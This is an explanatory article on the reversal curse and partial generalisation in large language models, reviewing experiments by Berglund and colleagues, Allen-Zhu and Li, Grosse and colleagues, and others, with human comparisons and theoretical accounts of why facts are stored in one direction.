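# Partial and fragmented generalisation in large language models: how learned knowledge holds up when it is tested in directions not seen in training

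## What does it mean to say that a model's knowledge is partial?

Partial generalisation means that a fact or skill a large language model has learned from one kind of text carries over to some new questions but not to others. A large language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that writes by predicting how a text continues. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, answered correctly when asked who Tom Cruise's mother is (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) but had no answer when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. This pair of questions became the standard illustration of the problem.

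### How a fact gets into a model

Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, describe a film script in which a person talks to an AI assistant, with the assistant's reply torn off. A machine that can sensibly predict the next word of any text could fill in the reply. Each word it predicts is added to the script, and it then predicts the next word from the longer script until the reply is complete. Real models follow the same procedure but predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.

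The model's predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are a long list of numbers. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion of them. At two bytes each, they fill a 140-gigabyte file (Willison, 2023).

Next-token training sets these numbers. The training program presents a text up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and the program shifts the weights slightly so that the token that really followed becomes more probable. Over a whole text x_1, …, x_n, this amounts to raising the sum

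log P(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Each term in the training loss measures how well the model predicts a token from the tokens before it. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" therefore raises the probability of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", but the loss for that sentence has no term for the probability of "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) likewise describes models' knowledge as conditional probabilities learned from the training texts. The same weights are used for both predictions, so training on one could in principle improve the other, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

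A language model picks up facts by learning to predict text. In a talk automatically transcribed in *Andrej_Karpathy_voice / output.txt*, posted by Fafadalilian, Karpathy gave the example of the Wikipedia article on Ruth Handler, the inventor of the Barbie doll. To predict its words well, the model's weights have to hold something about when she was born, when she died and what she did. He compared the weights to a zip file of the internet, roughly a hundredth the size of the original, except that they keep only the gist rather than every letter. When a model generates text freely, it may produce a product page with an ISBN of about the right length that probably belongs to no book, or a roughly correct paragraph about a fish, the blacknose dace, that isn't copied from any source. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the details are invented or roughly correct.

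Fine-tuning continues the same training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use it to turn a model that predicts web text into an assistant. Karpathy's example was a set of 100,000 conversations written by hired people who follow the company's instructions. Researchers also use fine-tuning to teach a model invented facts. They make up a person and train the model on sentences they write about that person, so they know exactly in what form each fact appeared in training.

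Knowledge that a model has stored this way is called in-weights knowledge. A model can also use information in its prompt, the text it is given when it answers, and this is called in-context knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans compares the two in his talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, using the question of whether B is true. In one version, the prompt also contains the premises "A implies B" and "A". In the other, the premises appeared in separate training documents, the prompt contains only the question, and the model must answer without writing out any steps.

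Evans told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that models that memorised who Tom Cruise's mother is during training fail when given her name and asked for her son, but succeed when the memorised sentence is in the prompt. So the models can make the inference, but have trouble when they must retrieve the premise from their weights.

### What one right answer shows

A right answer shows only that the model's weights make the right continuation probable after that particular question. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives the example of song lyrics, which nearly always appear in one order and which capable models fail to recall in the opposite order. Many people who can sing a song through would also struggle to say which line comes before a given one.

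The same paper gives a reason to think that much factual knowledge is in a similar position to lyrics. Word and topic frequencies follow Zipf's law, which means that a few items appear very often and most appear rarely. Many facts therefore appear in the training texts rarely or only once, and a fact written down once appears in only one direction. Facts about Tom Cruise's family are probably better documented than most.

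A stricter idea of knowing a fact comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that a mind that can grasp *a* in relation to *b* can also grasp *b* in relation to *a*. Marcus saw the Tom Cruise failure as the problem they had warned about in neural networks. He called the models' memory "pointillistic", meaning that the answer depends on the precise details of the question and on what was in the training set.

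Some readers of Language Log's *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on a linguistics blog, argued that a model that doesn't reverse a statement is being properly careful, because "is" often can't be reversed. Socrates is a man, but it doesn't follow that "man" means Socrates. A mother may have several sons, so "Who is her son?" may not have a single answer. Other readers replied that a careful reasoner would list the sons or ask which one was meant. They also pointed to the invented sentences in the experiments, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", where the definite article makes it clear that the statement can be reversed. I find the replies more convincing for sentences of that kind.

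The objection still puts a duty on testers, who should ask only for what the training sentence really implies.

Wrong answers need to be interpreted as carefully as right ones. The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son* reports that GPT-4, when asked who her son is, refused to answer on the grounds of the "privacy of non-public persons". Such refusals come from how a company trains its assistant and are weak evidence of what the weights store.

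The famous Tom Cruise example is also no longer a reliable test. *LLM suffer from the Reversal Curse*, a newsletter item from Ben's Bites, contains the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", and many other write-ups contain something similar. A model trained on web text from after 2023 has probably seen the fact stated in both directions, so a correct answer now wouldn't show that it had worked out the reverse for itself.

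### Six directions for one fact

Suppose a model's training data states a fact only as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and the model completes that sentence correctly. A tester can then check the model's knowledge of that fact in at least six other ways.

| Direction | Test | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | Can a model that learned "A is B" answer when given B? |
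| Reworded | What is the name of the woman who gave birth to Tom Cruise? | Must a fact be seen in several wordings or languages before it can be retrieved? |
| In another language | Wie heißt die Mutter von Tom Cruise? | Must a fact be seen in several wordings or languages before it can be retrieved? |
| Compared with another fact | Whose mother's first name comes earlier in the alphabet, Tom Cruise's or Brad Pitt's? | Can a model compare or combine facts that it can recite? |
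| Joined to a second fact | Who is the mother of the actor who played Maverick in *Top Gun*? | Can a model compare or combine facts that it can recite? |
| After a change to the fact | If someone alters the weights so that the model names a different mother, do the answers to the other questions change too? | What follows for people who rely on, edit or delete stored knowledge? |

These tests require different things of the model. Rewording and translation leave the fact unchanged, so the model has nothing to infer, and a failure can't easily be blamed on faulty inference. A direct question asks for the name that came second in the training sentence, while a reverse question asks for the name that came first, which the model has seen only before the other name.

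A comparison needs two stored facts at once, and the answer may not appear in either training sentence. The *Top Gun* question is a two-hop question, meaning that it joins two facts through a middle term it doesn't name. Researchers call that term, here Tom Cruise, the bridge entity.

A model's score on two-hop questions means little unless we know whether it was allowed to write out its reasoning before answering. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, a 2023 blog post, explains that this chain of thought helps because models reason well over information in the prompt, but often fail at the same task when they must answer immediately from what is stored in their weights. A model that first writes "Maverick was played by Tom Cruise" has half of the problem in its prompt when it works on the rest.

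Knowledge editing is a different sort of test. Researchers adjust the weights so that the model outputs a different fact, then check which of its other answers change to match.

### Karpathy's two remarks

In September 2023, Lukas Berglund, Evans and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to produce A when given B, and named this the reversal curse. Karpathy responded on Twitter, where, according to The Decoder, he spoke of "patchy" knowledge and described the reversal curse as a special case of a "weird partial generalization". Ben's Bites paraphrased the same post as saying that models learn a thing in the specific direction of the context window in which it occurred, and may not generalise when asked from another direction. Karpathy added that he still had no great intuition for this.

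In Karpathy's remark, as Ben's Bites reports it, "context window" means the training text around the fact. The term usually means the text a model can take in at one time, so readers tend to think of a chat. If the training text led from the son to the mother, the model learned the fact in that direction.

He returned to the subject in the November 2023 talk. He said that models seem to build some kind of knowledge database, but a strange and imperfect one, and gave the two Tom Cruise questions as his example. He described the knowledge as "weird" and "kind of one-dimensional", and said that one has to "ask it from a certain direction". He added that nobody really knows why, because one can only measure whether a model's answer works and with what probability.

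In his September post, Karpathy went well beyond the paper that prompted it, in which Berglund and colleagues tested reversal. He took reversal to be one instance of a general pattern, which implies that models should fail in other directions too. He also linked the pattern to the training text, which implies that models should be able to recall a fact from more directions if they saw it in more varied texts. Researchers can test both implications. Karpathy didn't say which directions fail or how often, whether a fact that appears in enough different places can ever be recalled from every direction, or whether larger models would do better.

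"One-dimensional" is the looser phrase, and it is probably a mistake to lean on it. Taken literally it would rule out the success with rewordings that any user of a chatbot sees daily, whereas "partial" leaves room for it. In any case these were observations by an experienced engineer. Karpathy ran no experiment and offered a single example, taken from a model whose training data he did not describe. They are worth having as a hypothesis. (Two years later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he proposed building models with less stored knowledge.)

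### Missing, unreached or in pieces

People who call a model's knowledge patchy may have any of three claims in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

The simplest interpretation is that the model has not stored the fact. This is a natural guess for a model that fails every question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But GPT-4 can name her as Tom Cruise's mother, so it has stored something. For GPT-4, the claim has to be the narrower one that nothing in the weights makes "Tom Cruise" more likely after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". "The Reversal Curse" reports a finding of this kind in its abstract, which Language Log reprinted. After training on "A is B", models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one when asked about B.

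Alternatively, the model may have encoded the fact, meaning that its weights hold it, but fail to recall it when asked. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* leans towards this explanation and draws on human memory to support it. It describes recall as a kind of search, in which a person brings up contextual clues until one leads to the fact. Evans, too, remarked that people find it harder to retrieve information in reverse order, such as the alphabet.

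Marcus rejected the comparison with people. He wouldn't want a calculator to slow down on awkward numbers just because a human would, and he expects a computer to make the best use of the information it has. That is a fair standard for a machine, but it doesn't settle whether a model lacks a fact or holds it and can't retrieve it, because either would be a defect.

If recall is the problem, another cue should elicit the fact where the plain question fails, but this is only a test of recall if the cue doesn't supply the fact itself. The Decoder's reporter found that GPT-4 could connect mother and son once both had come up in the same chat, but by then the fact was in the prompt, so the model no longer had to recall it. GPT-4 also explained its failure by describing how it retrieves information. That explanation is even weaker evidence, because a model can make up a plausible account of its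 own workings just as it can make up a plausible ISBN.

The remaining claim is that the model stores the fact in several unconnected pieces. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, offers a version of this claim. It attributes the failure to models' internal representations of concepts, which it describes as inconsistent, meaning that one concept has no single stable form, and entangled, meaning that separate concepts are mixed together. On this view, the model may treat "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" at the end of one sentence and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" at the start of another as something like two unlinked entries.

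The remedy depends on which claim is true. A missing link calls for more training, but if a fact is only hard to recall, a better question or letting the model reason before answering may be enough. Correct answers can't rule out that the knowledge is stored in separate pieces. A model could answer the reversed, reworded and German versions of the question correctly using a separate association for each, learned from different texts. The test in the last row of the table would expose this, by changing the answer to one question and checking whether the other answers change too.

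## Can a model that learned "A is B" answer when given B?

Ordinary language models that had learned "A is B" could not answer when given B in any of the controlled tests below, unless the question itself mentioned A or their training texts also stated the fact in the other order. Berglund and colleagues wanted to show that models fail at this, which is hard to prove because some untried way of training might succeed, so much of their paper describes attempts to get the models to answer correctly.

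### Invented people, one order at a time

For their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. They split the facts into three groups of 30. The first group always put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and the second always put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, hoping the model would learn the general pattern that facts occur in both orders. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on all of these documents and then tested it on the one-order facts, using wordings held out from training.

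The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, correctly answered 96.7% of the direct questions about description-first facts and 50.0% of those about name-first facts. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The model scored 0.1% on the reverse questions about description-first facts and 0.0% on those about name-first facts.

Training could make the correct name ten times more likely to follow the description, and the model would still score zero if another continuation was more likely. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues took the name-first facts and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve comparisons, which covered three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3. The correct name was slightly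 less likely than the random one in eleven of the twelve, but the runs share the same 30 facts, so this pattern is weak evidence that training made it less likely. The lack of a significant difference is stronger evidence of failure than the zero scores, because it means that training left no detectable link from the description back to the name.

None of the changes the researchers tried helped the models answer in the reverse direction. They varied the learning rate and batch size for both GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1. They enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each fact. A small GPT-3 trained on this set answered 99.9% of direct questions about description-first facts but none of the reverse ones. They also tried prompt tuning, which trains a set of numbers placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Llama-1 then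 predicted the description well from the name, but predicted the name no better from the right description than from somebody else's. The paraphrases and the group of facts given in both orders were meant to help too, but didn't.

Berglund and colleagues also ran an experiment with instructions instead of facts. They wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One training set used instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other used "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both sets also included the plain question followed by its answer for 1,000 of the pairs, so that a model could learn how the instructions relate to behaviour. The remaining 100 pairs served as the test. Llama-1 models of three sizes scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the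 answer first. Even the correct answers in the second case were probably luck, because the answers fit their questions in meaning, and a model that reuses a learned answer of the right kind will occasionally give the correct one.

The models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Given three worked examples followed by the statement, every size of GPT-3 reversed the facts with 100% accuracy, except that the smallest scored 96.67% on those that put the description first. The smallest model has 350 million parameters, so the task is not demanding.

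### Does "is" mean "equals"?

The complaint that "is" can express membership rather than identity mostly doesn't apply to the invented sentences, because they use definite articles. It did apply to an example in the first version of the paper's abstract, "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany". A commenter on Language Log pointed out that Friedrich Ebert was the ninth if the count starts in 1871. The later version uses Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space, instead.

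The objection also assumes that the experiment tests logic. Berglund and colleagues concede that nobody can test directly whether a model has deduced "B is A", because models are trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. They argue instead that a good predictor would give "B is A" a higher probability after seeing "A is B", because people who state a fact in one order often state it in the other too, sometimes in the next sentence.

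In the online debate about the paper, one of its authors went further and argued that even a relation that can't be reversed shows that two things are connected. "Anna taught Ben" doesn't imply that Ben taught Anna, but it should make Anna a more likely name than most in a sentence about Ben. The comparison with random names found no sign of even this weak association, and caution about the meaning of "is" can't explain its absence.

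### Real celebrities

The experiment with real people is the best known and the weakest, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training texts contained. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For each pair they then asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent. Since the parent might have other children, they asked ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. (A figure caption in the paper gives 28%, perhaps the average over the ten tries.)

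The 79% and 33% scores measure different sets of questions, though people usually quote them side by side. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. On those pairs its score for the direct question is 100% by construction, so the gap is wider than the one between 79% and 33%.

The authors call their conclusion from this experiment tentative. They suppose that sentences running from parent to celebrity are rarer in the training texts than sentences running the other way, but they couldn't check. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid talking about private individuals, so they tested Llama-1 models without any assistant training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so such training can't fully explain the gap.

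Tom Cruise was an unlucky example because his mother goes by more than one name, and an author of the paper later agreed that they should have featured someone else. *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, a forum comment, suggests first checking that the model can name a celebrity's parent, then asking the reverse question in a separate conversation where the child's name has not appeared. It recommends minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', because a model could otherwise guess the child from the shared surname, as with Craig and Chris Hemsworth. Some of GPT-4's 33% accuracy may have come from such guesses.

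### The same failure in models trained from scratch

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) ruled out fine-tuning as the sole explanation for the failure to answer in reverse by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. In fine-tuning, a few thousand sentences adjust a model that has already learned almost everything it will know, which could have accounted for the earlier results. Each biography began with the person's name, then gave their date and city of birth, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. The models then had to name a person from these attributes, a task called inverse search.

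In the easiest version, the question gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name. There were 400 first names, so random guessing would be right about once in 400 tries. The models scored near zero, even though Allen-Zhu and Li had trained them on reverse questions and correct answers about half of the people (50,000) and tested them on the other half. This is strong evidence against the idea that models merely fail to recognise which statements can be reversed. Using larger networks, rewording the biographies and including up to five million people made no difference. Accuracy rose only when the biographies mentioned some of the attributes before the name, and in that case, as Allen-Zhu and Li note, the search is no longer inverse.

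They also tried GPT-4 on material it had probably seen many times. The paper and the authors' conference slides, also titled *Physics of Language Models*, report these accuracies from 2023:

| Task for GPT-4 | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Give the next or the previous sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| Give a person's birth date from the name, or the name from birth date, city and occupation | 99% | 42% |
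| Complete a four-character Chinese idiom (backward: its first character) | 90.6% | 17.6% |
| Give the other line of a well-known pair of Chinese verses | 66.5% | 7.3% |

The result in the first row is dramatic, but the test is unfair because few readers of Jane Austen could supply the sentence before a given one. The idioms are a better test. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a Chinese speaker with a middle-school education should get more than 80% of the first characters right, though they did not measure this. The 42% for names includes half marks for answers with only the first or last name correct.

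The Bible looked like an exception because GPT-4 could often give the verse that comes before a quoted one. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it first wrote down the number of the quoted verse, say 9:5, then subtracted one and recited 9:4. Verse numbers appear on the web both before and after their verses, so the training texts contain both directions the model used, from verse to number and from number to verse.

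Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". This fits their experiments with left-to-right models trained in the usual way, but it is too strong a claim about all possible models, because changes to the training or design can alter the outcome, as the next section describes. In 2026, *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* still treated the failure as a basic limit of transformers, the network design behind most language models, while presenting a different design that overcomes it.

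Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found the same asymmetry without asking a model any questions. An influence function estimates how much adding a given text to a model's training set would change the probability the model assigns to a given answer, without retraining the model. The researchers noticed that the real training texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the man. So they made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of many sentences about it.

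Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, though not to zero. Grosse and colleagues deleted the words about the presidency from the reversed sentence, and the remaining influence did not change. The reversed sentence had only made the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general, without adding anything about what Pfaff was president of. Sentences about gleem, an invented substance composed of hydrogenium and oxium, showed the same pattern.

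The results for translation were similar. For a request to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence by a factor of ten or more, but in the example they print it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020. These estimates are for pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters, and pretraining is the stage that Berglund and colleagues lacked the resources to test. However, an influence function describes only small changes around a finished model. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that some nonlinear process during training might still carry knowledge across word orders without showing up in their measurements.

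### It matters whether the name comes first

Most of the failures described so far come from open questions, where the model has to produce the missing half of the fact. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They trained each model on a mixture of the name-first and description-first facts invented by Berglund and colleagues. They also tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models, in per cent.

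| Order in training | Open question: description | Open question: name | Choose the description | Choose the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 91.5–97.4 | 0.3–3.9 | 65.3–74.7 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | 4.9–11.1 | 84.6–94.2 | 24.2–28.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse, but the multiple-choice results are stranger. When the training facts put the name first, the models could pick the right name from a list, although they almost never produced it unaided. When the facts put the description first, the same models guessed on multiple-choice questions, even when they could answer the same question in open form. For example, a model can say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, but it chooses at random when given four names that include the composer's.

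Lin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models start recall from names. When they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. With real celebrities, the figure was always above 90%. One model, whose training texts said that Uriah Hawthorne had composed "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose Pendleton. If recall starts from names, a model choosing the name for a name-first fact can recall the description that goes with each option and compare it with the question, without having to recall anything in reverse. With a description-first fact, starting from the name gives the model no description to compare.

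Lin and colleagues tried to remove the habit by extending the training on description-first facts from 3 passes through the data to 20, but accuracy stayed near chance. They also added multiple-choice questions with answers about other invented people, some with the reasoning spelled out. The models improved only on questions about those people. Lin and colleagues don't know where the habit comes from, and they did not show that the leading commercial models share it.

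Lin and colleagues take the multiple-choice success as evidence that models understand that A and B are equivalent but are bad at backward recall. The models might instead simply pick whichever name appeared near the description in training. Lin and colleagues reply that the same models failed on the description-first facts, even though those names and descriptions had also appeared together in training. This reply is reasonable but doesn't quite settle the question, because a model might be able to look up co-occurrence only from the name.

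### Do people do any better?

Much of the online argument was about whether this defect is specific to machines. *The "Reversal Curse": you still aren't antropomorphising enough*, a forum post, describes it as the associative recall asymmetry known from human memory, which depends on how salient each item is. On this account, people also store the fact about Tom Cruise's mother under his name and would have trouble recalling it from hers. A fair test on people would ask one group who Tom Cruise's mother is and a separate group who her son is, because the first question contains the answer to the second.

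Berglund and colleagues accept part of the comparison. Psychologists have long known that people find it harder to recall backwards than forwards, and studies show that primates often fail to apply a learned association in the reverse order in time. But people can still recall backwards, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a score of zero.

People who learn to go from A to B also seem able to go from B to A, at least for simple pairs learned in a laboratory. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training and stimulus overlap*, Navarro and Wasserman (2025) report that nearly all earlier demonstrations of this symmetry were flawed, because either the participants had unintentionally received backward training or the two items had been visible at the same time. They ran two experiments in which people learned arbitrary pairings without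 backward training, and in the second they also put a one-second gap between the items. People still showed robust symmetry.

Only Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), gave people and models the same material. Their participants learned an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess from true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, with the two names always in the same order. They then judged statements with the names swapped and statements that required chaining several comparisons. Of the 72 people, 54 learned the training statements well enough to be included in the analysis. They averaged about 90% on the whole test when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley and 86% when it put Presley higher. Their accuracy was also high on the swapped statements. Three fine-tuned models of about 70 billion parameters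 recalled every training statement but scored at chance on the swapped ones.

The models failed on these statements even though they contain both names, so including A in the question doesn't always lead a model to the right answer. Co-occurrence can't distinguish the true statements from the false ones, because the same two names appear together in both. The failure gives some support to the explanation that the multiple-choice results reflect co-occurrence, but the two tasks differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence.

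The comparison also slightly favoured people, who could take their time over each answer, whereas the fine-tuned models had to answer at once. Many participants reported working out the whole ranking in their heads. Those who relied less on a ranking took longer over swapped statements than over familiar ones, which suggests that they were recalling the original statement and reversing it on the spot. This is similar to a model reasoning over a fact in its prompt, since the person has already recalled the statement before reversing it. The human advantage may come more from what people do with a fact while they study and before they reply than from how they store it.

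### Does the failure matter?

Some critics accepted all of this but questioned whether it mattered. They argued that a departure from logic is a fault only if it makes the model less useful. In their view, if people often want to know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, the answer will appear in the training texts in that order and the model will learn it; otherwise, the gap harms nobody. They added that storing every relation in both directions would take up capacity, and that many relations are false when reversed.

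Berglund and colleagues agree with much of this. They expect large, varied training sets to state useful facts several times and in different orders, which would mask the problem. But they note that rarely mentioned facts may hardly ever appear in reverse. In the debate, one of them added that a fact can be important to research and still be scarce in the training texts, because it is new or because people have underrated it. The reversal curse also interested them because they were investigating which conclusions a model can draw from its training documents when those documents aren't in the prompt, including conclusions about its own situation. They came across the curse during that work, where it is useful to know what models can't infer.

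The critics' argument works well for celebrity trivia but is weaker wherever texts run in one direction and the people who need them start from the other end. For example, a medical textbook names a rare disease and then lists its signs, while a doctor begins with the signs. Neither side presented data on whether models lose much in such cases. The critics did predict that fixing the reversal curse would bring no large gains on any benchmark that wasn't built to contain reversals, which researchers can test.

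## Why is a fact stored in one direction, and can different training change that?

The most direct explanation of the reversal curse is that training on a sentence that puts A before B never rewards the model for predicting A from B. Most of the training schemes that reduce the failure make the model predict in that direction too. They recover many of the missing answers, but the model then seems to store one fact as two separate entries.

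### What one training step changes

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the feed-forward part acts as a key-value memory. Each entry has a key, which is a pattern to look for, and a value, which the layer adds to its output when the pattern turns up:

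FF(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, k_i and v_i are the key and value of entry i, and f is a function that lets strong matches through and suppresses weak ones.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda used this picture to explain the Tom Cruise example. When the model reads "Tom Cruise", an early attention step copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". A feed-forward entry responds to the combination by producing "Mary" as the next output, and "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" for the outputs after it. Later attention steps carry those two words to the positions where the model outputs them. Nanda presented this as an intuition about how such a lookup could work, not as a measurement.

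Suppose the model now trains on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and let g be the change in the layer's output that would make "Mary" more likely. A training step of size η changes each entry as follows:

change in v_i = η f(k_i · x) g

change in k_i = η f′(k_i · x) (v_i · g) x

The more strongly "Tom Cruise's mother is" activated the entry, the further the value moves towards "Mary". The key moves towards x if the value already helps to predict "Mary". Together these changes strengthen a lookup from Tom Cruise to his mother.

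The question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" produces a different x. Answering it requires an entry whose key matches the mother and whose value favours "Tom". The training step did nothing to build one, because "Tom" is the first word of the training sentence and comes before any mention of the mother.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a version of this for two very small models. The simpler model is a table Θ with a row for each input word and a column for each word it can predict. Training on the pair (i, j) raises the cell Θ_ij, but the reverse question depends on Θ_ji. For the other model, a one-layer transformer, they proved that the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while that of the reverse answer stays no higher than a blind guess (1/M for a vocabulary of M words), even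 though the training set includes other pairs in both directions. A 24-layer model behaved the same way when trained on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. For those 60, the probability of the reverse answer stayed flat or fell.

A loss that rewarded both orders equally would avoid this, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained that way on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John".

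The problem is less absolute in practice than the proof suggests. The proof assumes training data in which the second name of a one-direction pair appears only at the end of a sentence, so the model is never trained to predict what follows that name, and the name's row in the table stays at zero. Real texts also put names in the middle of sentences, so training does fill in their rows, but with whatever follows the name, which may be very little for a rare name. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* argues that there is no reason for a model to use capacity on information about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, because her name hardly ever appears.

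### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

The forward entries do contain enough information to answer the reverse question. In the table Θ, a forward question reads along A's row, and the reverse answer is the row with the highest figure in B's column. Bayes' rule gives the exact calculation:

p(A|B) = p(B|A) p(A) / Σ_A′ p(B|A′) p(A′)

Here p(B|A) is the forward prediction, p(A) is how likely A is before B is known, and the sum runs over every candidate A′.

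Suppose a model knows the mothers of four people, and someone asks whose mother Ruth is. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Likelihood beforehand | Forward prediction of "Ruth" | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 8% |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 87% |
| Carla | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 3% |
| David | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2% |

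The products add up to 0.103, and Ben accounts for 0.090 of that. To find him, the model had to answer the forward question four times, including for three people who have no connection to Ruth.

With a million candidates, it would have to answer the forward question a million times. At a hundredth of a second each, one after another, this would take nearly three hours. A model that answers at once has only a fixed number of layers to work with before it writes the next word, and next-token training on forward facts gives it no reason to learn such a search. (A model that thinks before answering can write down some candidates and check them, which covers a small part of the search.)

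Small errors also add up. Suppose the million candidates are equally likely beforehand, and the model predicts "Ruth" with a probability of 0.9 for Ben and 1 in 100,000 for everybody else. The probabilities for the others sum to about 10, so Ben's share of the total is only about 8%. He is still 90,000 times more likely than any other candidate, and a full search would find him, but a model that picked its answer at random in proportion to these shares would usually name somebody else.

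Bayes' rule connects the two directions only if the model's predictions are consistent with each other, and next-token training doesn't require them to be. Training fits p(B|A) to texts in which A comes first and p(A|B) to texts in which B comes first. A model can therefore fit the first kind of text perfectly without improving on the second.

### One person, two representations

The loss may not be the whole explanation. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun trained ordinary transformers on invented facts in which each entity was a single unit with its own set of numbers, instead of a name made of tokens. The models saw many facts in both directions and others in only one. On the missing directions, they reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This is the average score when a right answer ranked first earns 1, second earns 1/2, third earns 1/3, and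 so on. Transformers can therefore learn from next-token training to reverse facts they have seen in only one direction. But when Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0%.

The first result is hard to reconcile with the failure of Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer model, whose entities were also single tokens. The training data may explain the difference. Wang and Sun taught the rule with at least 2,500 entities, while Zhu and colleagues used 140 pairs. Wang and Sun also gave each entity several relations, so a test entity had usually appeared first in some other fact. Neither team tested which of these differences matters.

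Wang and Sun trace the failure with names to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the question of how a brain joins scattered information about one thing. A transformer's lower layers turn a name it reads into a concept, while its upper layers form the concept for a name it is about to write. Wang and Sun suspect that training fails to link the two concepts.

They also describe a second cause, which they call entanglement. Different people share first names and surnames, so learning about one person disturbs what the model holds about another. If α and β are the activations that two names produce in a layer, a and b are the resulting concepts, and L is the loss, a training step changes the first concept by

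Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the correction a needs. The second is spillover from b, which grows with the overlap between the two names.

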